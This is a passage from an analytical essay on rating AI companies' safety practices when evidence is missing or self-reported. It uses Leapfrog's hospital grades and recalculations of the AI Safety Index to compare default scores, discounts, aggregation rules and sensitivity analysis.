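The right-hand side is the average true score of all the silent companies. If a fifth of companies never measured, $t$ is about 3.1, and if half never measured, it is about 4.1. These values are also the best guesses for a silent company's score, so a default of zero would again be too low.

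For some indicators, however, a company's failure to gather evidence should itself lower the score. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much AI helps people cause harm, for the flagship models it assessed. If an indicator measures whether a company ran such a trial, a company that didn't should score zero.

### Three rules for silent hospitals

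The best evidence on how these rules work in practice comes from the Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that grades hospitals' safety from A to F. It uses up to 22 measures, some from Medicare data and some from its own voluntary survey. Since 2024 it has used three different rules for hospitals that skip the survey.

Until autumn 2024, when a hospital did not report, Leapfrog reused its scores from up to four earlier rounds of grades, or used the average of comparable hospitals if there were none. Leapfrog Group's *Final Updates to the Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Methodology for Fall 2024* (2024) replaced that average with a pessimistic default on four measures. Non-reporting hospitals without recent scores got 15 points for computerised prescribing, 25 for bar-code checks on medication, 5 for intensive-care staffing and 15 for hand hygiene. These are the points for "Limited Achievement",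 and Healthcare Brew says the method is based on the lowest score of a participating hospital.

Leapfrog gave some good reasons for the change. Hospitals that answered its survey only in some years performed worse than those that answered every year. It also worried that a hospital whose performance had dropped would stop answering and get the average score. Recent surveys covered 78% of beds at eligible hospitals, so Leapfrog called a refusal "itself a data point". These are reasons to score hospitals that don't answer below average, but they don't show that those hospitals are as bad as the worst participants.

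Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures in 2021, when they still took part. Healthcare Dive reports that the new rule gave them 60. Their safety may have got worse since 2021, but the 60 points weren't evidence of that.

The five hospitals sued, and in March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) held that Leapfrog's approach was unfair and deceptive under state law. Judge Donald Middlebrooks rejected the idea that hospitals skip the survey to hide poor safety, since completing it takes a lot of time. The five hospitals had stopped participating during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they were under severe strain.

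Leapfrog Group has also counted some hospitals that couldn't answer as having refused. In a 2025 survey document, it said that hospitals missing at least 15 days of data because of a cyberattack or natural disaster could report this, but that for their safety grade they would count as having declined to respond.

The judge could not conclusively determine whether the four default scores meaningfully affected grades, though he thought several considerations suggested they did, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*. In its defence, Leapfrog Group says that more than 400 hospitals skipped the survey in spring 2025 and still got better grades than the five that sued.

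Leapfrog has appealed, and the schedule in *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2026) runs until 18 December. Florida's attorney general has also sued Leapfrog (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*).

After the ruling, Leapfrog stopped grading hospitals that did not disclose their practices, which left 450 hospitals without a grade in spring 2026. D grades fell from 224 to 55 and F grades from 22 to 5, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores*. Someone comparing only the totals might think that American hospitals had become much safer in six months.

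If nothing else had changed, these figures would mean that about 41% of the removed hospitals previously had a D or an F, compared with under 3% of the hospitals that kept a grade. The default scores could have caused this gap, or the hospitals that didn't report could really be less safe. It isn't possible to tell from the grades how much each contributed.

The rules seem to have changed scores much more than behaviour. More than 400 hospitals stayed out of the survey while the penalty was in force. Castro (2026), in *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*, counts 447 hospitals without a grade in autumn 2026, after Leapfrog had dropped the penalty. In July, Leapfrog Group (2026) announced record participation of more than 2,400 hospitals. This is weak evidence that the penalty was unnecessary, because hospitals knew Leapfrog was working on a new method and can't earn an A if they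 stay out.

One lesson for AI raters is to put any warning where readers will see it. Leapfrog promised to mark default scores on each hospital's page, but a patient who saw only an F wouldn't have known that the grade was partly based on an assumption.

### Poor transparency and poor practice in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. It tries to choose indicators for which public evidence reveals real differences, but some gaps remain, and its reviewers treated them differently. Some reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation.

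All three companies got an F for governance and accountability, while Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against someone who reported a sexual assault. The difference may be fair, since the grade also covers company structure and policies, but having no known incidents did little to raise the other three companies' grades.

Chinese companies are especially hard to score because much of what they do responds to regulation instead of voluntary pledges. China requires algorithm filings, security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. So a company can give its regulator information it never publishes. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain so they don't judge these companies only by American and European disclosure habits.

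Inferring a company's practices from the law works better for some indicators than others. A legal duty to label AI-generated content is decent evidence that a large Chinese company does so. But the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the risks of the most advanced AI or specify how to assess them. A rater therefore can't infer from the law that DeepSeek tests whether its models would help someone make biological weapons.

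The law also can't explain differences between companies that are all subject to it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek got an F. Reviewers said they raised the first two grades slightly because those companies have dedicated safety teams. Having such a team is a better basis for a ranking than the law, because it is a fact about the companies themselves.

### Inference from news reports and expert judgement

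News reports can reveal practices that companies wouldn't disclose, and the Future of Life Institute credits investigative journalism with doing so. But journalists watch famous companies more closely, so an obscure company can look safer just because fewer of its incidents are reported.

Press coverage also affects how much a rater can learn from an absence of bad news. If a company has had 5 incidents and journalists independently uncover each with a probability of 60%, the chance that none becomes public is 1%. If they uncover each with a probability of 10%, that chance is 59%. A clean record is therefore quite good evidence about a heavily covered company such as OpenAI, but very weak evidence about one that few reporters cover.

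Something similar may have affected the index's assessment of military work. Reviewers explicitly weighed this work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral seek defence contracts. The reported link between Anthropic's model and a strike on a school had drawn a lot of attention. Anthropic still got the highest grade in that domain, so the effect can't have been decisive. A link to civilian deaths is also serious however a rater learns of it. But a rater who marks down one company for military work should look for the same evidence about the others.

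Wang and colleagues excluded news altogether. A rater could instead include it by running the same searches for every company, including in Chinese and French, and scoring confirmed facts rather than the number of articles. If a company gets little news coverage, finding nothing should leave its score unchanged.

Expert judgement is also only moderately consistent. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently gave yes-or-no scores to the same companies and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76%. If each had said yes about 53% of the time, the average final score, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so their actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. They were judging published documents, and experts who infer a safety culture from scattered news stories will probably agree less.

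An inferred value is better than an automatic zero or a peer average when the rater can base it on specific facts, such as a law or a court ruling. The rater should state those facts, give a range and mark the score as low certainty. Without such facts, an inferred value is just another default.

### Whether a discount encourages verification

Discounting self-reports gives honest companies a reason to invite outside checks, but it can also make not disclosing more attractive. Which effect is stronger depends on the score a company gets for practices it doesn't disclose.

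Suppose a rater gives companies that disclose nothing a default score of 3 and shrinks other scores towards it, using a reliability of 0.6 for self-reports and 0.9 for outside checks. Two companies both deserve a 6, but one of them claims a 9.

| Company | Stays silent | Self-report | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves 6, reports 6 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Deserves 6, reports 9 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 |

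The honest company gains 0.9 points from an outside check, and without a discount it would gain nothing. The company that exaggerates loses 0.9 points, so it will avoid the check. The rater could change that only by setting the reliability of self-reports below 0.45. But this would also push the honest company's self-reported score below 4.4, even if it couldn't afford an audit. The cheapest audits cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

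Both companies still score better by reporting than by staying silent. Shrinkage preserves this incentive for any company scoring above the default, as long as silent companies receive the default and disclosure has no drawbacks. If disclosure has drawbacks equivalent to losing one point, it is worthwhile only for scores above $3 + 1/r$. This threshold is 4.0 with no discount, 4.7 when $r$ is 0.6 and 5.2 when $r$ is 0.45. A steep discount therefore discourages disclosure mainly among companies that score only moderately above the default.

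The incentive to disclose is weakest when a rater discounts self-reports heavily but scores undisclosed practices generously. If a rater multiplies self-reports by 0.6 and fills gaps with a peer average of 6, a company that honestly reports an 8 gets 4.8, but would get 6 if it disclosed nothing. Raters should check for this before publishing by calculating what each company would score if it withdrew its disclosures.

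Companies also need time to respond to a discount. Leapfrog announced its new default in May 2024 and applied it to hospitals that hadn't submitted the survey by the end of August. That may be enough time to complete a survey, but even a limited outside audit of an AI company can take a few months. A rater who wants more verification should announce the discount at least one edition in advance and say exactly which checks would remove it.

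## Combining discounted indicators into one rating

A discount on one indicator can change a company's overall rating a lot or not at all, depending on how the rater combines the indicators. Suppose a company scores 9, 9, 9 and 3 on four equally important indicators, and the rater takes 2 points off one of them because its evidence is weak:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Arithmetic mean, capped at 6 |
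|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 7.5 | 6.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 points off a 9 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 points off the 3 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1 | 6 |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, lets strong indicators make up fully for a weak one, so the discount lowers the rating by half a point whichever indicator it applies to. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. Strong indicators make up for a weak one only partly, and the same discount lowers the rating about four times as much when applied to the 3 as to a 9. The minimum uses only the weakest indicator's score. The cap limits the rating to 6 until outsiders have checked the company's claims, and neither discount changes that rating because the average stays above 6.

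### What each rule does to a discount

The three uncapped rules belong to one family:

$$M_p = \left(\sum_i w_i x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the weights add up to 1, and the lower $p$ is, the less a strong score can make up for a weak one. The arithmetic mean has $p = 1$, the geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which uses this family of means to measure AI abilities, recommends values between −1 and 1. It objects to the minimum because the score changes only when the weakest domain does, so a company could improve everything else and get no credit.

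The geometric mean gives companies a stronger reason to fix their worst problems than the arithmetic mean does. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.1 and 6. If each country raises one of its lowest scores by a point, the first country's geometric mean rises by 19% and the second's by 4%.

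Shrinking indicators before taking their geometric mean can raise a company's rating because its evidence is unreliable. Suppose a company reports 9, 9, 9 and 0, so its geometric mean is 0. A rater who considers the evidence unreliable shrinks each score towards a default of 4, with a reliability of 0.6. The scores become 7, 7, 7 and 1.6, and their geometric mean rises to 4.8. With the arithmetic mean, the composite falls from 6.75 to 5.65, and the result is the same whether the rater shrinks the four indicators or their average.

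Reweighting by reliability still has no effect under the geometric mean when all of a company's evidence is equally poor.

Taking the lowest indicator score as the overall rating penalises noisy evidence as a side effect. If a company deserves a 7 on all four indicators but each score has a typical random error of 2 points, the lowest score will average about 4.9. If outsiders have checked everything and the typical error is 0.5, it will average about 6.5. This penalty is a poor substitute for a deliberate discount because it also grows with the number of indicators, so a company would look worse just because the rater examined it more thoroughly.

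Taking the minimum can also make the composite's margin of error harder to calculate. The usual method depends on how much the composite moves when each component changes slightly. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) points out that this amount has no single value when two components tie for the lowest score. Such ties are common with letter grades. For example, five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have an F in at least two domains.

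A milder option is to take the minimum within each indicator and then average across indicators. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers this for test results, taking a model's lowest score on each item across several test conditions and then averaging those scores. A rater could do something similar when a system card and an outside test disagree about the same practice, although a real contradiction deserves investigation before the rater picks a number.

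Unlike discounts, caps lower only high scores. With a cap of 6, an unverified 9 becomes a 6, while an unverified 5 is unchanged. This suits self-reports, since companies have most reason to exaggerate high claims. The drawback is that a company above the cap can't raise its score through better safety work until it also gets better evidence.

A percentage penalty on the final score lets companies above the threshold keep different scores. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, score 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI. They cut a country's total by 4% for one documented case of its government using an AI system that poses unacceptable risks, and by 10% for four or more. They apply the cut last so that good scores elsewhere can't fully offset the misuse. But the penalty is small enough that a country with a raw score of 80 and four cases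 gets 72, which is still higher than the score of a country with a clean record and a 70.

### How often the rule changes the ranking

The choice of mean can change a ranking a lot or very little. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well language models handle long documents, compared four rules on 26 models. Switching among the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means ($p = -1$) moved no model by more than three places from the paper's default ranking. By contrast, when Adeleke and colleagues ranked countries, using the geometric mean changed their ranking more than any other choice they tested.

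The difference comes largely from zeros and uneven scores. Many countries have no policy on some subjects, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Adeleke and colleagues had to add 50 points to the scores before calculating the mean and subtract 50 afterwards. AI companies look more like these countries than like the 26 language models, because many have done nothing in at least one domain.

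The rule can also determine which company ranks first when scores are close. In the safety framework ratings of Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's four dimension scores are 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, and OpenAI's are 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean | 32.4% | 33.0% |
| Minimum | 21% | 28% |

Anthropic leads on the published arithmetic mean because of its high governance score. OpenAI's scores are more even, which the other two rules favor. Neither order is more correct in general. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if good governance can make up for a poor analysis of risks, but governance may achieve little if a company hasn't identified the risks it faces.

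The OECD also describes a method that doesn't let strengths make up for weaknesses at all. It compares companies in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each one is ahead. A lead of one point counts the same as a lead of fifty, which protects the ranking from small errors but ignores large differences. A discount therefore has no effect until it changes which company is ahead on an indicator. The indicator's whole weight then moves to the other company.

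### The AI Safety Index recalculated

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index gives each company a letter grade in each of six domains, so anyone can try other rules for combining them. The table converts the grades to numbers on the institute's scale, where a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0.

| Company | Published score | Arithmetic mean of letters | Geometric mean | Minimum |
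|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The recalculated arithmetic means are all below the published scores because the letters round down. For example, a domain average of 2.6 appears as a C+, which is worth 2.3. Rounding also reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has the higher published score, but Alibaba Cloud's letters are at least as good in every domain, so Z.ai must have lost more to rounding. The published scores imply that Z.ai lost about 0.31 points per domain and Alibaba Cloud about 0.19.

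All six companies below Google DeepMind have an F in existential safety, so the geometric mean gives them all zero. That is too harsh on Meta, which got a C- for its safety framework. Adding half the scale (2.15 points) before the calculation and subtracting it afterwards, as Adeleke and colleagues do, gives Meta 1.00, Alibaba Cloud 0.62 and Z.ai 0.50. The order then matches that of the arithmetic mean of the letter grades.

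The order of the top three is hard to change by reweighting the domains. Anthropic's letter grade is equal to or higher than OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is equal to or higher than Google DeepMind's. With those grades, no set of weights applied to all companies can reverse either pair. Unrounded scores could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because the institute says OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where both have a C+. OpenAI's lead there must be less than 0.4 points, the width of the C+ band. If the other domains are weighted equally, even a lead that large would put OpenAI first overall only if risk assessment carried more than about 57% of the total weight.

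Discounts that differ by company could change the order of the top three much more easily. Google DeepMind trails OpenAI by 0.27 points, or about 6% of the scale. If OpenAI's evidence overstated its safety by 10% of the scale and Google DeepMind's by 3%, a correct discount would put Google DeepMind ahead. OpenAI would move ahead of Anthropic if Anthropic's evidence overstated its safety by about 9% of the scale more than OpenAI's did.

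Capping each domain at a C unless it has full outside verification would erase some of these differences. If no company had that verification, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at 1.88 and Google DeepMind would get 1.78. Anthropic would lose its entire lead over OpenAI, including the part it earned with better safety work.

The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Meta has a higher overall score than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it got a D- in current harms while they each got a C-. This domain uses outside benchmarks more than any other, and reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results. One reviewer marked Meta down over children's safety and cited a $375 million jury finding, which is also evidence from outside the company.

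On letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms carried more than 39% of the weight instead of a sixth. Z.ai would need 44%. Reweighting by reliability probably wouldn't raise their weight that much. If current harms had a reliability of 0.9 and the other domains 0.6, the weight of current harms would rise only to 23%. With current harms still at 0.9, the other domains would need a reliability below about 0.28 for Alibaba Cloud to pass Meta.

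Equal weights also don't give the domains equal influence on the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes comparing an indicator's stated weight with its actual influence, which depends on how much the scores vary and how they correlate. A simple way to do this for the index is to divide the variance of the nine companies' letter averages among the domains. Existential safety accounts for 11% of the variance and governance for 20%, though each has a weight of 17%. Almost every company did badly on existential safety, so it does less to separate them. Shrinkage also pulls scores closer together, so a heavily discounted domain loses influence even if the rater doesn't change its weight.

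### Several indicators from one system card

Indicators that rest on the same system card share its errors, and a rater who ignores this will publish too narrow a margin. Suppose a company has six equally weighted indicators, each with a typical error of 2 points. Five of them come from the same system card, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The sixth comes from an unrelated outside test. The variance of the error in the average is

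$$\frac{6 \times 2^2 + 20 \times 0.8 \times 2^2}{36} \approx 2.44$$

Five of the six indicators share the card, so the variance of the combined rating includes 20 covariance terms, one for each ordered pair of those five. The typical error is the square root of that variance, about 1.6 points. A rater who assumed that all six errors were independent would calculate 0.8 points and publish a margin of error half as wide as it should be. Together, the six indicators are about as accurate as 1.6 independent ones.

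Shared errors also make spot checks more informative. Suppose an outsider checks one of the five indicators and finds that the card overstated it by 2 points. Correcting only that indicator lowers the composite by 0.3. But with a correlation of 0.8 between errors, the best guess is that the other four are each 1.6 points too high. Correcting all five lowers the composite by 1.4.

Indicators scored from the same system card can cover completely different practices, such as cyberattack tests and bug bounties, and still share errors that come from the same optimistic writer. This problem is different from what the OECD calls double counting, which happens when two indicators measure nearly the same thing. One OECD example is an index of electronic business that counted both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD advises against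 cutting weights because of a correlation alone, since the two indicators may still measure different things that both matter.

If two indicators measure the same practice, the rater can merge them or split one weight between them. If they only share a source, it is better to keep their weights, widen the margin, and look for a second source, because merging them would give several separate practices too little weight. In the example, treating the card as one indicator would give the outside test half of the total weight and reduce the typical error only from 1.6 to 1.4.

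Indicators can also be negatively correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between models' abilities on two safety benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AHB, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Averaging the two gives many models a similar middling score, whichever benchmark they did well on. A rater should publish such results separately.

### Testing a ranking with sensitivity analysis

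Raters must choose weights, discounts and default values, but they can show how much the ranking depends on those choices. The OECD recommends giving each uncertain choice a range of plausible values, drawing one value for each at random, and recalculating every rank. After thousands of repetitions, the rater reports each company's median rank and the range that contains 90% of its ranks.

The OECD tested how the method of building an index of 23 countries' technological achievement affected their rankings. It varied the weights, the aggregation rule, how it put indicators on a common scale, the experts who set the weights, and whether it left out an indicator. Countries moved by almost three places on average. South Korea ranked 5th with the arithmetic mean and 16th with the geometric mean. The OECD concluded that if these variations reflected real disagreement among experts, the index wasn't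 a robust measure. The results varied much less when it always used the arithmetic mean.

The same analysis can show which choices matter most. The aggregation rule alone explained about a quarter of the variation in how far countries moved, and leaving out an indicator explained 15%. About half came from combinations of choices, which a rater who changes one assumption at a time will miss.

For AI companies, the simulation should also draw one error for each document and apply it to every indicator that relies on that document. It should draw a separate amount of overstatement for each company.

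Some raters already publish ranges of ranks. Adeleke and colleagues place China 42nd among countries, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. Norway is first in every version they report. But these ranges are narrower than they could be. After finding that the geometric mean changed the ranking most, Adeleke and colleagues used only versions with an arithmetic mean and dropped each country's best and worst results. They defend this as consistent with the index's design. That is reasonable if readers accept the design, but readers then can't use the ranges to judge how much the design affects the ranking.

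A rough version for the AI Safety Index can be done by hand. The first test in the table leaves out one domain at a time, using the letter grades. The second subtracts a different amount from each company's published score to correct for possible overstatement. The amounts range from 6 to 20 points out of 100, which is the range of average gaps in the WHO comparison.

| Company | Published rank | Range if one domain is left out | Range if overstatement differs by company |
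|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4–6 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5–7 | 4–9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5–6 | 4–9 |
| xAI | 7 | 5–7 | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 8–9 | 5–9 |

The index holds up well under the first test. xAI rises above the two Chinese companies only when the current harms domain, which it failed, is removed. The index holds up much less well under the second test. The top three companies stay ahead of the other six in every case, but their order isn't reliable, and the ranks below Meta are barely informative.

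The second column of ranges shows the most extreme possibilities, not likely outcomes. It probably exaggerates the uncertainty for companies at the bottom, because a company that publishes almost nothing has few claims to overstate. It also applies the discount to the whole score, including the parts that come from outside tests. But individual companies could differ by more than these averages did.

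### One discounted number or two ratings

A single discounted number is easy to rank, but it hides the reason for a low score. Company A reports a 7.0 that nobody has checked, and a rater who deducts the average gap of 1.3 points publishes 5.7. Suppose outsiders have confirmed a score of 5.7 for another company, C. The two companies look identical, though A needs an audit and C needs better safeguards. A customer choosing between them would also want to know that A could be much better or worse than its score, while C probably isn't.

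A score with a separate certainty rating keeps that information, but like GRADE's labels, the rating doesn't show whether the score is more likely to be too high or too low. The rater should therefore adjust the score for any known bias and use the certainty rating for the remaining doubt. When nobody has measured the bias, as with AI companies, the rater can print the reported score and show the effect of a plausible deduction beside it: "7.0 reported, 5.0 to 6.4 if A overstates as much as countries did."

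The rater also has to combine the certainty ratings of many indicators into one. GRADE's usual rule of taking the lowest rating among the critical outcomes works for a handful of outcomes. With 37 indicators, at least one important one will almost always have very low certainty, so almost every company would get the same label. A more useful figure is the share of the total weight that outsiders have verified. Company A would get 0%, or 30% if outsiders confirmed its capability tests. A company could raise this share by inviting checks only where it expects to do well, so the rater should list which indicators the checks covered.

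The strongest argument for a single number is that people may ignore the second rating. Investors' apparent overreliance on subprime bond ratings gives this some support. But the research on those ratings didn't compare one number with two, so it can't show that a discounted number would have served investors better. They might have been just as overconfident in a lower grade.

A rater could test this before publishing. One group of readers would see discounted scores for companies A and C, and another would see the reported scores with certainty ratings. Both groups would then say which company they think is safer, how sure they are, and what each company should do next. If the second group ranked the companies by reported score alone, the rater would have a good reason to put the discount into the score.

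Journalists need some kind of order for headlines, and the ranges of ranks can be used to group companies without overstating the differences between them. Under the second test, the AI Safety Index supports two groups, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the first and the other six companies in the second. Readers could use the groups, like the margins of error in the World Bank's governance indicators, to see which differences are too small to rely on. A journalist could still report that Anthropic had the highest score, but the table would no longer imply that the sixth company is clearly safer than the seventh.
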